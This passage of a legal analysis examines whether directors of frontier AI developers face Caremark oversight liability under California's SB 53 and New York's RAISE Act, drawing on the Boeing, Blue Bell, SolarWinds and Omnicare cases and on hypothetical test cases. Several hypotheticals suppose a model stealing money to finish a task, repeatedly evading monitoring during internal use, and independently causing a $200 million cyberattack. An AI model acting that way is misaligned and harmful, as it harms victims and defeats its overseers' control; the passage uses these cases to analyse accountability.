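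Zurn let Boeing's stockholders proceed with claims that the board had no system for monitoring airplane safety and that it ignored warnings. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the second claim concerned the months between the crashes. The suit settled for $237.5 million.

Her wording helps the AI stockholder. She wrote that directors could be liable for "turning a blind eye to a red flag representing airplane safety problems". She did not say that the flag had to represent a breach of an aviation rule. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the ruling in a series of product-safety cases about failure to oversee a company's "core risks", a phrase that is also broader than legal compliance.

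The court refused to dismiss the claim against Boeing's directors even though the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. This gives only limited support to a stockholder suing an AI developer's directors, because the Boeing plaintiffs also alleged that the company's technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A company that obtains approval by deception has not complied with the law. An AI developer that gives California an accurate account of a dangerous model has not deceived its regulator in this way.

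In the 2026 door-plug case, the same judge classified many reports about Boeing's manufacturing problems as warnings of business risk. Her two rulings are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes claims that a board had no system for learning about a risk from claims that it ignored warnings. In 2021, she considered passenger safety important enough that the board needed some such system, and Boeing's board had set up a safety committee in August 2019. Once directors have a system, their failure to act looks like bad faith only if they received a sufficiently clear warning of illegality or corporate trauma.

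### Whether catastrophic risk is mission-critical

Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics acknowledges that Delaware judges have given "no clear yardstick" for what makes a risk mission-critical. The center infers from the cases that the label fits legal requirements that govern a company's only line of business, or one of its key operations, where breaking them could stop the company from operating. It also thinks AI risks are more likely to lead to *Caremark* claims where AI is the essence of the business, which is a good description of Anthropic and OpenAI.

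Alphabet and Meta have large businesses that don't depend on selling frontier models, but this probably doesn't exempt them. Boeing also made military equipment, and commercial airplanes brought in about 62 percent of its 2017 revenue. Stanford Law School makes a similar point about self-improving AI systems. A company with ten products that all depend on the same system may lose more from a failure than a company with one product.

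A better objection is that safety is part of what an airline or ice cream buyer pays for. Troutman quotes Strine as saying that one of Blue Bell's most central issues was whether the only product it made "is safe to eat". But a company that buys an AI model to write software mostly wants good software. If extremists used the model to help them kill people with a nerve agent, the victims might never have used it, and its paying customers might have been satisfied with it beforehand.

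Still, the duty protects the company, and harm that its product does to strangers can ruin it. OpenAI delayed some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, even though nobody is known to have died. Lawsuits, investigations and lost customers after sixty deaths would presumably be much more disruptive. Directors of a frontier developer would have trouble arguing that this risk was too peripheral to be reported to them.

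Meson, a corporate lawyer who writes about companies that adopt AI, proposes a narrower test. He would ask whether a system materially affects a risk at the core of the company's business or compliance obligations, "not merely whether the system could produce a harmful output". This qualification is sensible because nearly every general-purpose model can produce something harmful. His test would not exclude catastrophic risk at a large frontier developer, because two states require the developer to have protocols for that risk.

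### Food and aviation law prohibited the danger

It is harder to show that the states have regulated catastrophic risk the way Congress regulated contaminated food. The Justice Department prosecuted Blue Bell over the outbreak, and the company pleaded guilty in 2020 to two misdemeanor counts of distributing adulterated ice cream. It paid $17.25 million in criminal penalties and $2.1 million to settle civil claims over ice cream made in insanitary conditions and sold to federal facilities.

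Selling the contaminated ice cream was therefore illegal, however good the company's records were. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a company knew about the contamination to convict it of this misdemeanor. When tests found listeria, Blue Bell had warning of both a danger and a possible crime.

Aviation law also sets safety standards, and regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive declaring that "an unsafe condition exists" and requiring changes to the flight manuals. Muilenburg understood that this had legal consequences. He worried in an email to Boeing's chief financial officer that the manual might become "a compliance item that restricts near-term deliveries".

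Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act outlaws a model for giving expert help with nerve agents. The stockholder uses "regulated" both for hazards that the law forbids and for hazards that it requires a company to write about. *Marchand* and the 2021 Boeing ruling concern forbidden hazards, so they do not establish what a board must do about hazards that the company must write about.

The language of *Marchand* confirms this. The court called food safety the "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue" facing a food company, as quoted in Spivey, Phillips and Pryor's *The Blue Bell ice cream Listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019). It had no reason to separate safety from compliance, since food law required safe food. When it stated the duty in general terms, it referred to compliance. The passage quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations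 on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) describes a board that makes no effort to learn about a "compliance issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation".

Suppose Congress had never banned contaminated food and had instead required ice cream makers to publish and follow a plan for controlling listeria. Blue Bell publishes a weak plan and follows it, and three people die. If its directors had never arranged to hear anything about listeria, they would still be exposed to liability, because they could not have known whether the company was following its plan. If they had received the test results, discussed them and decided to keep selling, the stockholder could not show that they had ignored a violation of that law.

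An AI developer's board likewise can't tell whether the company is following its framework unless it hears about the dangers the company has found. So *Marchand* gives good support to a no-system claim against directors who leave catastrophic risk entirely to management, even if management files every report on time. It gives much less support to a claim against directors who hear about the danger and approve a release that the framework allows.

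### What the statutes add

The stockholder would reply that the AI statutes are about more than disclosure. The text that the California Legislature passed includes the finding about due care and another that expresses concern about models developed without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". This second finding mentions malicious uses and malfunctions, so it covers both misuse and misalignment risk.

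Findings don't bind developers, but they can help a court interpret the operative text, such as the word "mitigate" in the definition of a framework. A court could conclude from them that a framework with safeguards far too weak for the danger doesn't qualify. The directors would then face a breach of the statute itself. But the court would have no statutory standard for how much mitigation is enough.

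SB 53's duties are also "cumulative" with those that a developer already has, and they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The directors therefore can't argue that California made the attorney general's penalty the only consequence of a dangerous release, or that a developer that complies with SB 53 has met every legal duty it owes. The clause preserves a *Caremark* claim that some other law would support, but it doesn't create that other law. The AmSouth ruling suggests that the statute's safety purpose doesn't create it either.

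California's protections for employees support both sides. They separately cover employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk and those who report a violation of the act, which suggests that not every such danger is a violation. On the other hand, the protections also require directors to see employees' anonymous reports every quarter. Strine could say that Blue Bell's regulations did not usually concern the board, but this rule plainly does. It strengthens the case that directors must be informed about the danger, though it doesn't specify how much danger they should accept.

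### Negligence, product liability and crime

If another law already forbids what the developer did, the stockholder doesn't need SB 53 to forbid it as well. The obvious candidates are negligence, product liability and criminal law.

**Negligence** law requires people and companies to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others. The victims' families would argue that a careful developer would not have released the model after its testers' warning. The developer might answer that it owed no duty to strangers, or that the extremists' crime was the real cause of the deaths. Courts sometimes hold a defendant liable for failing to guard against someone else's crime, particularly where the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. Given the testers' report, the developer would find it difficult to call this crime unforeseeable.

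The families would also have to show what reasonable care requires of an AI developer. Meson expects courts to consult voluntary standards such as the federal AI Risk Management Framework, as they have in other fields, though he concedes that there is not yet a body of decisions citing it. A developer's own voluntary policies and its competitors' practices could also be evidence. A family's lawyer could present Anthropic's and OpenAI's older safety policies to a jury even if the companies kept those policies out of their SB 53 frameworks.

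**Product liability** can apply even to a careful seller if its product was defective. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let some product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a teenager had used before his suicide, to the extent they concerned the app's design rather than ideas expressed in it. California has long allowed injured bystanders to bring product liability claims, so the victims of a nerve agent would not need to have used the model.

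The breadth of product liability is a disadvantage for the stockholder. A company can owe damages without being careless, so a judgment against it doesn't show that it broke a rule its directors knew about. The damages look more like a cost of selling a risky product.

**Criminal law** would give the stockholder the clearest illegal act to allege, but it applies to fewer cases. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly help someone make or use a chemical weapon. If the directors learned that a particular customer was using the model to make a nerve agent and told staff to leave the account open, they could face prosecution, and the stockholder could bring a *Massey* claim without relying on SB 53. Knowing only that some unidentified customer might one day misuse the model is probably not enough for criminal liability.

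California's involuntary manslaughter law does not require that kind of knowledge. It can apply to a company whose gross, reckless disregard for life causes a death. The utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of the crime in 2020 after its equipment started the Camp Fire. A prosecutor could try the same theory against a developer that released a model despite a grave warning, although no such case against an AI developer is known.

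Misalignment fits criminal law less well. If a model steals money to finish a task and nobody told it to steal, perhaps no person had the intent that theft requires. SB 53 deals with this by covering conduct that would have been a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human". California can therefore treat the risk as catastrophic without making the developer guilty of theft. The position changes if people at the company learn what the model is doing and choose to let it continue.

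### Whether a duty of care is positive law

If the release was negligent but not criminal, the stockholder must persuade a Delaware judge that breaching the company's common-law duty of care to the public is the kind of lawbreaking that directors must monitor for. That duty comes from court decisions rather than a statute, and it is separate from the duty of care that directors owe to the company.

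There is a respectable argument that the safety risk itself is covered, because judge-made law binds companies as much as statutes do. In *Bingle*, the SolarWinds case, Glasscock refused to treat regulatory guidance and a stock exchange's guide as positive law on cybersecurity, but neither imposed the duty that the plaintiffs needed. Negligence law does impose a duty. Delaware also charters corporations only for lawful business, and that rule doesn't appear to distinguish between law made by legislatures and law made by courts.

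However, directors can rarely know in advance that they are breaching this duty. Unlike a bank's board, which can tell whether the bank filed a report, a developer's board usually can't know whether a jury will later find that a safeguard that stopped half the dangerous requests was unreasonable. To conclude that the board acted in bad faith, a judge would have to find that the risk was excessive and that the directors knew it. The judge would then be reviewing the kind of decision that Bainbridge wanted to leave to boards.

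If ordinary negligence counted as illegality for this purpose, the distinction between business risk and legal-compliance risk would also lose most of its meaning. A trucking company that gives drivers tight schedules may be liable in negligence when one of them crashes. An aircraft maker that uses inexperienced workers may also be liable in negligence, yet Zurn classified reports about Boeing's inexperienced workforce as business risk in 2026. That classification would then be hard to explain, although the plaintiffs may never have made this argument to her.

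A judge could reasonably take a middle course and treat negligence as illegality only where the directors understood that the company was acting unlawfully. For example, a court might already have held the company liable for the same practice, or the board might have released a model without stronger safeguards after the general counsel warned that doing so would be grossly negligent. The stockholder would then have evidence of a conscious decision to break the law, and it would not matter that SB 53 sets no safety standard. No known Delaware ruling settles whether such evidence is enough, and few boards will have minutes that record it so clearly.

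### Commentators on the reach of the duty

Among writers on AI, Eran Kahana comes closest to the safety-risk reading. His March 2026 post for Stanford Law School is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the mechanisms it uses to improve itself, so that each version is better at making the next. He advises treating control of these systems as a compliance and safety obligation, but only when their changes last and compound and humans have limited control over the process.

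Kahana argues that companies often deliberately make these systems hard to oversee, for instance by turning off permanent logs to improve performance or letting a model deploy its own code without a second approval. He thinks bad faith is easier to claim because such choices save money. That inference seems too quick, since ordinary business decisions also save money at some risk, and engineers may have made the choice without telling the board. Kahana partly accepts this. He says a governance failure alone is not enough, and looks for evidence that directors were "specifically advised of the risk" and went ahead without requiring adequate reports.

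He also qualifies the comparison with Blue Bell. He calls the safety and controllability of self-improving AI a "plausible candidate" for mission-critical treatment, but says that "no court has yet so held". He notes that *Marchand* involved an immediate physical danger and established regulation, and that Delaware courts have not automatically extended its approach to software. He would treat a developer's failure to report to the state under SB 53 as one fact in a larger case, not as an independent ground for oversight liability. His argument supports a duty to find out whether anyone can control the system, but it doesn't make directors liable for accepting a risk that they have properly examined.

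Matera writes that boards need reporting systems tailored to the risk "when compliance or minimizing safety risks are critical". He mentions safety separately from compliance, which helps the stockholder's argument. But he is mainly discussing companies that rely on AI for monitoring, such as a bank that uses it to detect money laundering. If that system fails, the bank may break laws that already apply to it. A model that helps extremists raises a different problem, and Matera offers the stockholder no new rule for that problem because he insists that AI leaves the legal standard unchanged.

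Scholars who study oversight more generally have also found the doctrine growing stronger, but they still tie it to legal compliance. Roy Shapira's *A New Caremark Era* (2021) attributes much of the change to stockholders' better access to internal company documents. On his account, plaintiffs began to survive motions to dismiss largely because they could plead better facts, which doesn't imply that boards became responsible for new kinds of risk. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, emphasizes directors' duty to obtain information about mission-critical legal risks instead of relying on whatever management chooses to tell them. Her argument would help a stockholder whose board never asked about nerve agents, but it is about deterring corporate misconduct, so it doesn't settle whether the duty covers a release that is lawful but dangerous.

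After leaving the bench, Strine returned to the subject in *Caremark and ESG, Perfect Together* (2021), in which he, Kirby Smith and Reilly Steel advised boards to combine legal compliance with their environmental and social goals. They argued that a company that tries to do better than the law requires is less likely to break the law. An AI developer could follow that advice by adopting stricter safeguards than its framework promises. But the advice assumes that a company may choose how far to exceed the legal minimum, and the safety-risk reading would take away much of that choice.

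## What truthful statements and internal reports demand

The stockholder in the nerve-agent example may not need the safety-risk reading if the developer made a false statement about the danger. Both statutes forbid such statements, so making one can violate positive law even on the documents-only reading. And a company can hardly tell whether its statements about a risk are true unless it knows something about the risk.

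### What the ban covers

The California Legislature prohibited frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibited large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains both bans, almost word for word.

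Neither statute limits its ban on false statements to the documents a developer has to publish. A blog post, a chief executive's interview or a confidential summary for state officials could also break it. But the ban only covers statements about catastrophic risk as the statutes define it, so a false claim that a model never helps anyone plan a shooting would probably fall outside it.

The attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The statutory wording also covers honest errors unless an exception applies, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini lists "prohibited deceptive statements" among the grounds for a penalty. The statutes do not define "materially". In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A court applying SB 53 might ask instead what would matter to officials or members of the public trying to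 judge the danger, and how often the safeguards fail would surely matter to them.

### The exception for reasonable mistakes

The ban does not apply to a statement "made in good faith" that was also "reasonable under the circumstances". To qualify, the developer must have believed the statement and had grounds to believe it.

Suppose a communications manager writes that a new model cannot give meaningful help with chemical weapons. She believes it because the engineers are competent and nobody has complained, but nobody has tested the model. If the claim is true, the company has broken no law and does not need the exception. If it is false, the company can show good faith but will struggle to show that the statement was reasonable, because it could have tested the model and didn't. It might have other grounds for the claim, such as recent tests of a very similar model.

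The company could avoid the problem by claiming less. It could truthfully say "We have not tested this model for chemical-weapons risk" without monitoring anything. The ban therefore requires a company to have evidence for its claims, but does not create a general duty to monitor catastrophic risk. Other provisions, however, require a large developer to follow its framework's procedures for assessing the risk and summarize the results with each new model, so it can't avoid making claims for long.

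A statement can also become wrong after publication, for example when someone discovers a new way around the safeguards. SB 53 forbids a developer to "make" a false statement but does not expressly require it to correct one that was reasonable at the time. A company would be unwise to rely on that omission, because if it repeats the claim to a customer after learning the truth, it has made the statement again. A prosecutor could argue that leaving the claim on the website also counts as making it again.

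A company can lose the exception through carelessness, but carelessness cannot make its directors liable under *Caremark*. The company might therefore be penalized for an honest system card that had no proper basis, without its directors being liable. The directors would be exposed to liability if they knew the card was wrong and did nothing, or if they had never set up a way to learn whether the company's safety reporting was sound.

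### A system card that contradicts the tests

Suppose the developer releases its model with a system card stating that the model's safeguards against chemical-weapons misuse are adequate. Two weeks earlier, the developer's own testers had found that the safeguards stopped only about half the attempts to get expert help with nerve agents.

The card contains a claim about how the company manages a catastrophic risk, so the ban applies. The claim is also material, because nobody who reads "adequate" would guess that half of all attempts succeed. The company's lawyers might say that the card's writers had not seen the test results. That would be evidence of good faith, but it is hard to call a safety claim reasonable if its writers never asked the company's own testers.

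A stronger argument would be that the results were out of date. If engineers had replaced the faulty filter and new tests had gone well, the card could be reasonable even though a bad report was still in the files. A court should judge the card by what the company knew on release day.

The stockholder's claim depends on what the directors knew and when. If they had both the test results and the draft card, and approved the card knowing it was false, they deliberately let the company break the law, and *Massey* would apply. If they learned of the contradiction only after publication and did not correct the card, the stockholder would have a claim that they ignored a warning. If they saw only the card, and the company had a working system for reporting safety problems to the board, the stockholder probably has neither claim.

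If its framework allowed the release, the company could lawfully have published the failure rate and released the model anyway. Few companies would want to do that, and legislators may have hoped that embarrassment would make models safer. Even if the company could redact the failure rate for public safety, it couldn't replace the rate with the word "adequate".

### When an opinion misleads

The lawyers' remaining argument is that "adequate" is an opinion and opinions can't be false. No court is known to have applied SB 53's ban, so both sides would probably turn to securities law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

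Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing homes. When it offered stock to the public, it said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from those manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the stock then sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which does not require proof that a company intended to deceive.

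Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an opinion is an untrue statement of fact if the speaker does not really hold it or if it includes a false supporting fact. A sincere opinion is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong. Her example was a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If there is no such technology, she has made a false statement, even if she sincerely believes the televisions have the highest resolution. An AI developer would likewise make a false statement if it wrote that it believed its safeguards were adequate because outside experts had tested them, when none had.

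Even a sincere opinion that contains no false facts can mislead by omission, because readers make assumptions about its basis. An investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" expects that the company has made some meaningful legal inquiry and that the opinion fits the information the company has. If the company never asked a lawyer, or went against its lawyers' advice without saying so, its opinion could mislead.

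The Court set a limit that helps developers. An opinion is not misleading merely because the company omits a fact it knows "cutting the other way." Reasonable readers don't expect all the evidence to agree, and they consider the surrounding caveats. The funds had pointed out that one of Omnicare's attorneys warned of a "heightened risk" in a particular contract. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone.

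Under that approach, a developer could call its safeguards adequate without mentioning one poor result among forty good ones. It could not safely omit a bad result on the main test of the danger it was describing, or the fact that it had run no test at all. *Omnicare* interprets a federal statute that protects investors, so California courts do not have to follow it. They might be stricter, since the public probably knows less about safety testing than investors do about legal opinions.

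### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

Nearly three years after SolarWinds disclosed the hack that led to the failed derivative suit in Delaware, the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024), in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, describe it as the first case in which the SEC charged a chief information security officer individually over alleged cybersecurity violations. The case centered on a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described its protections, including password rules and limits on employees' network access.

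In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, let the claims about the Security Statement proceed. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had given employees access to its entire network on a "largely indiscriminate basis" and that Brown knew staff did not follow the password policy. Engelmayer thought these failings mattered more because security was a key attribute of SolarWinds' products. The company objected that it had written the statement for customers, not investors, but he replied that false statements on a public website can support a securities fraud claim.

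Like the Security Statement, a system card makes specific claims about the company's practices, and people inside the company may have evidence that they are wrong. SB 53 is easier to violate than the fraud rules in the Security Statement case, because the SEC had to allege a guilty state of mind and California's attorney general does not have to.

Engelmayer dismissed most of the other claims, including one that would have extended a rule about records to cover security. Federal law requires public companies to have internal accounting controls, and the SEC argued that weak cybersecurity violated it because hackers had reached the company's assets. Engelmayer answered that this reading could let the agency regulate the padlocks on storage sheds and safety measures at water parks. A stockholder who argued that SB 53's ban on false statements also requires safe models would face a similar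 objection.

The case never reached a verdict. The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had settled in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), but on 20 November the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* cited the agency's discretion and the 2024 ruling. Its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) stated that the decision did not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. The 2024 ruling therefore shows that a claim over a specific security promise can survive a motion to dismiss, but nobody proved that the Security Statement was false.

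The SEC alleged that Brown knew about the password "solarwinds123", but the Delaware plaintiffs never alleged that the directors did. A company can therefore face a serious claim over a false statement even when its directors face none over their oversight.

### Vague and pessimistic statements

A developer can comply with the ban without reducing the danger, for example by making only vague statements. Engelmayer dismissed the claims over SolarWinds' press releases, blog posts and podcasts because the statements in them were puffery, meaning they were too general for an investor to rely on. A court might similarly decide that "we take safety extremely seriously" is not a material statement about catastrophic risk. Vagueness helps less in a system card that serves as the transparency report, because a large developer has to summarize the results of its risk assessments there.

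A pessimistic statement is even safer legally. SolarWinds had warned investors about its cybersecurity risks "in stark and dire terms", in Engelmayer's words, and he found the warning adequate. An AI developer could write that its model might help someone kill thousands of people and that its safeguards might not prevent this. If that is true, the developer has complied with the ban and can release the model. But Downes and colleagues note that a warning can mislead if it describes a risk as hypothetical when the risk has already materialized. A developer whose safeguards fail in half of all tests would mislead readers by writing that they "could fail".

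If a statement about safeguards is inaccurate, a board can therefore comply with the law either by improving the safeguards or by describing them less favorably, and changing the description costs much less.

### What employees tell the board

California's act makes it harder for directors to remain ignorant. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To use it, they need only a good-faith belief that there is a substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The company must then give the person who reported the concern monthly updates on its investigation and response.

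At least once a quarter, the company must share these disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. If an employee accuses the entire board, the company does not have to show the complaint to any director.

The rule makes it harder to claim that a developer's directors had no reporting system at all. But a complaint channel gives the board only what worried employees choose to report. If the board relied on that channel alone, it would learn nothing about nerve-agent risks in a quarter when no one complained. After *Marchand*, it could not count on a judge to accept this as a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central danger.

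The rule also helps a stockholder prove what directors knew. The disclosures will probably be among the formal board materials that stockholders can seek under Section 220. Stockholders could not get them through California's public records law, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports from it. A director who refused to read a disclosure because of what it might contain would look much worse than one who failed to read it, perhaps only through carelessness.

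Directors do not have to believe every complaint, and they receive management's response along with it. Suppose a tester reports that the system card contradicts the test results, and management replies that engineers have replaced the filter and will test it again. The board can reasonably wait for the new results if management promises them soon. Next quarter, the tester reports that nobody ran the tests and the card is still online, and management replies that the matter is under review. If the directors do nothing now, they have ignored a specific warning that the company is breaking a specific law.

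### What the company tells the state

Directors can also learn about internal-use risk from the summaries that large developers send to the state. These matter especially for misalignment risk, which can appear while staff are using a model in-house, before any customer has it. Neither statute requires the board to see the summaries, but they are an obvious thing to request for a board that wants to know about the risk. Incident reports to the state are an equally obvious warning.

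The wording covers "any assessment" of the risk, so a developer that had not assessed the risk might claim it had nothing to summarize. But the developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, and the developer must comply with that framework.

The summaries also make it risky for a developer to tell officials one thing and the public another. Suppose a developer tells New York in confidence that a model has repeatedly evaded monitoring, but states on its website that the model is under reliable control. The New York office that receives the summaries must consider passing them to the attorney general where appropriate, so a prosecutor could have both statements. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

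### Why knowing about a danger is not enough

Directors' knowledge of a danger becomes evidence of bad faith when they also know of a duty that the company is breaching or that they are neglecting. A motorcycle maker's directors know that some customers will die on its motorcycles, but they are not acting in bad faith by selling the motorcycles, because the sale is lawful and everyone understands that riding is dangerous.

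The AI statutes impose some duties of that kind on the company, such as keeping its safety statements true and following its framework. If the company has done both, the directors' knowledge that the safeguards fail half the time does not show that anyone has broken either statute.

The stockholder could still cite the precedents about corporate trauma, but they would help little if the minutes showed that the directors had questioned the testers and considered a delay.

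Even under the documents-only reading, directors who want to oversee the accuracy of safety statements need a system in which someone compares those statements with the test results and reports serious discrepancies.

### Warnings from an insurer and from lawyers

Insurers that cover directors and officers have begun to consider gaps between what a company disclosed and what its leadership and board knew. Sarah Abrams, head of claims at Baleen Specialty, expects plaintiffs to use transparency reports and frameworks when an incident reveals such a gap. She cites SolarWinds as an example of how mandated security disclosures can lead to claims of misrepresentation, breach of fiduciary duty or failed oversight.

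SolarWinds is a slightly awkward example because the disclosures that got the company into trouble were voluntary. Engelmayer dismissed the claims over its securities filings and kept only those over the Security Statement, which no law had required the company to publish, as Downes and colleagues point out. They advise companies to check the accuracy of what they publish outside their securities filings, and to vet technology leaders' public statements as carefully as those of the most senior executives. For an AI developer, that would mean checking the head of safety's interviews and posts as well as the system card.

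Abrams also suggests that internal complaints and California's employee protections could create a "paper trail" for *Caremark* suits. She predicts that claims will be brought but doesn't predict that they will succeed. Insurers have reason to worry even about weak claims because they often pay to defend them. The same trail would also contain the company's responses. If it showed that the board had read a tester's complaint in April and had the system card corrected in May, it would help the directors' defense.

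## Test cases and recoverable losses

A stockholder who can prove bad faith still has to show that the law covered what the directors ignored and that the company lost money because they ignored it. The six hypothetical cases below show when the three readings differ on the first requirement. Cases C and D also show how much the outcome can depend on the second.

In every case, both statutes are in force, the developer is large enough for them to apply in full, and its public statements are true unless the facts imply otherwise. "Exposed" means directors could face an oversight claim if they knew about the problem and consciously did nothing. It doesn't mean they would probably lose.

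| Case | Documents-only reading | Own-framework reading | Safety-risk reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The developer publishes no framework | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| B. Staff skip an outside test that the framework promised, and no harm follows | Not exposed | Exposed, mainly for a penalty | Exposed, mainly for a penalty |
| C. Staff skip the same test, and the model gives expert help in an attack that kills 60 people | Not exposed | Exposed for the penalty, and for the victims' judgment if the test would have prevented the attack | Exposed for the penalty, and for the judgment if action by the board would have prevented the attack |
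| D. The company fully follows a weak framework, and the same attack occurs | Not exposed | Not exposed | The duty covers the danger, but nothing suggests bad faith |
| E. As D, but advisers had told the directors that the framework did not reduce the risk | Exposed only if the document was too empty to count as a framework | Exposed only if the document was too empty to count as a framework | Exposed |
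| F. A model acting on its own does $200 million of damage in a cyberattack and kills no one | Exposed only over a missing report or a false statement | Also exposed over a broken promise | Probably no further exposure, unless much worse damage was foreseeable |

### How the cases come out

In **Case A**, the stockholder needs no theory about safety, because the company has broken the plainest duty in either statute. The claim still depends on what the directors knew. If the general counsel told them that the framework was online when it had not been published, the company owes a penalty, but the directors merely trusted their lawyer. If they knew the law required a framework and told management to wait until competitors had published theirs, the stockholder could bring a *Massey* claim. A board that never asked whether the company had any duties under the new laws would be open to a no-system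 claim.

In **case B**, suppose management told the directors about the missing test and the directors moved on to the next agenda item. The documents-only reading protects them. The company still owes the penalty, because the choice of reading affects only what directors must oversee.

That protection is weaker than it looks, because the company's transparency report must summarize how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that skipped the promised test must therefore either admit it or publish a misleading report, which is a documentation failure and counts under every reading. Few companies will want to admit skipping a test, so a skipped test will often lead to a disclosure violation as well.

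On the other two readings, the directors in case B are exposed to liability for ignoring the skipped test itself. They would have a good defense if they had told management to run the test by the end of the month. A late test would also break the promise, but directors who are trying to get it done are not acting in bad faith.

**Case C** adds sixty deaths but no new evidence about what the directors knew. They knew that staff had skipped a test, which is enough for a claim on the own-framework reading. They may not have known that the model could help someone make a nerve agent, because the skipped test might have been what revealed it. On the safety-risk reading, the stockholder would have to argue that the directors deliberately avoided finding out. An email from a director saying that it would be better not to have the results before the launch would strongly support that argument.

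The public suffers just as much in **case D**, but the directors are much safer from liability. The company promised only an internal review, carried it out and found nothing alarming. Even on the safety-risk reading, which makes the danger part of what the board had to oversee, the directors had a system and nobody warned them, and *Stone* protects directors whose good-faith system fails.

In **case E**, the result depends on what the advisers said. If they said the framework did not reduce the risk enough, the directors were warned of danger but not of illegality, and only the safety-risk reading helps the stockholder. If they said it did not reduce the risk at all, the directors may also have learned that the company was breaking the law, because a document that mitigates nothing arguably isn't a framework under either statute. The directors would then be exposed even on the documents-only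 reading, for knowingly leaving the company without a compliant framework.

Bad faith is easier to argue in case E than in case D, but the warning doesn't prove it. The directors might have questioned the advisers, heard a different view from the company's own engineers and honestly preferred it. A judge would look for some sign that they had considered the warning.

The $200 million loss in **Case F** is well below the $1 billion property threshold. But the definition of catastrophic risk depends on how much harm was foreseeable, not on how much occurred. If the model could foreseeably have done five times as much damage, the company was running a catastrophic risk. The promises in its framework about that risk would have applied before the attack, and directors who knew that staff were breaking those promises would be exposed to liability on the own-framework reading.

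If $200 million was about the worst that could have happened, neither statute covered the danger itself. The company might still have to compensate the victims for most of the damage. Its stockholder would then have a large loss to sue over, but the danger would be a compliance matter only if some other law applied, such as a computer-crime statute or an earlier court order. The directors would also have to have known that the company was violating that law or order.

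### What the company can recover

In a derivative suit, the company recovers the losses that the directors' breach caused it. In *Stone*, the stockholders wanted the directors to repay the $50 million that AmSouth had paid in fines and penalties. An AI developer's losses could include a penalty under SB 53, damages paid to victims, legal fees, the cost of an investigation and any lost business that the stockholder can prove. Harm to victims counts only to the extent that the company has had to pay for it.

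The breach must also have caused the loss. In *Caremark*, William Allen required proof that the directors' failure "proximately resulted in the losses complained of", though he noted that an earlier Delaware Supreme Court decision might instead require the directors to disprove causation. He was treating oversight as part of the duty of care, before *Stone* classified it under loyalty. No known decision has worked out how the causation requirement applies to a broken AI safety promise.

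"Proximately" means a loss can be too remote even if it would not have happened without the breach. Suppose a developer files an incident report a month late, and the bad publicity leads a customer to read its contract and notice an unrelated overcharge. The late report in a sense caused the refund, but few judges would make the directors pay it.

An outsider's crime is harder to connect to the board, and in *Bingle*, the SolarWinds case, Glasscock doubted whether the connection could ever be close enough. A stockholder in an AI company has a better argument than the SolarWinds plaintiffs did if the company promised a test specifically to stop people from using its model to make chemical weapons, because deaths from those weapons are the harm the test was meant to prevent.

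### Two billion dollars in cases C and D

Suppose California obtains the maximum $1 million penalty for the skipped test in case C, and the victims and their families win $2 billion in judgments against the company. Excluding legal fees and lost business, the company has lost $2.001 billion. In case D, it has broken neither statute, so it owes no penalty, but the victims and their families win the same $2 billion under negligence or product liability law.

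| Reading | Recoverable in case C | Recoverable in case D |
|---|---|---|
| Documents-only | $0 | $0 |
| Own-framework | $1 million, or $2.001 billion if the missing test caused the deaths | $0 |
| Safety-risk | Up to $2.001 billion | Up to $2 billion if the directors acted in bad faith, otherwise $0 |

In case C, the company had to pay the penalty because staff skipped the test, so directors who knowingly let that happen may have to repay it. The judgment is 2,000 times the penalty, and recovering it from the directors depends on whether the missing test led to the deaths.

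On the own-framework reading, the stockholder would have to establish several things:

1. The outside test would have found that the model gave expert help with nerve agents.
2. The company would then have delayed the release or added effective safeguards.
3. The extremists would not have succeeded anyway, for example with another company's model.

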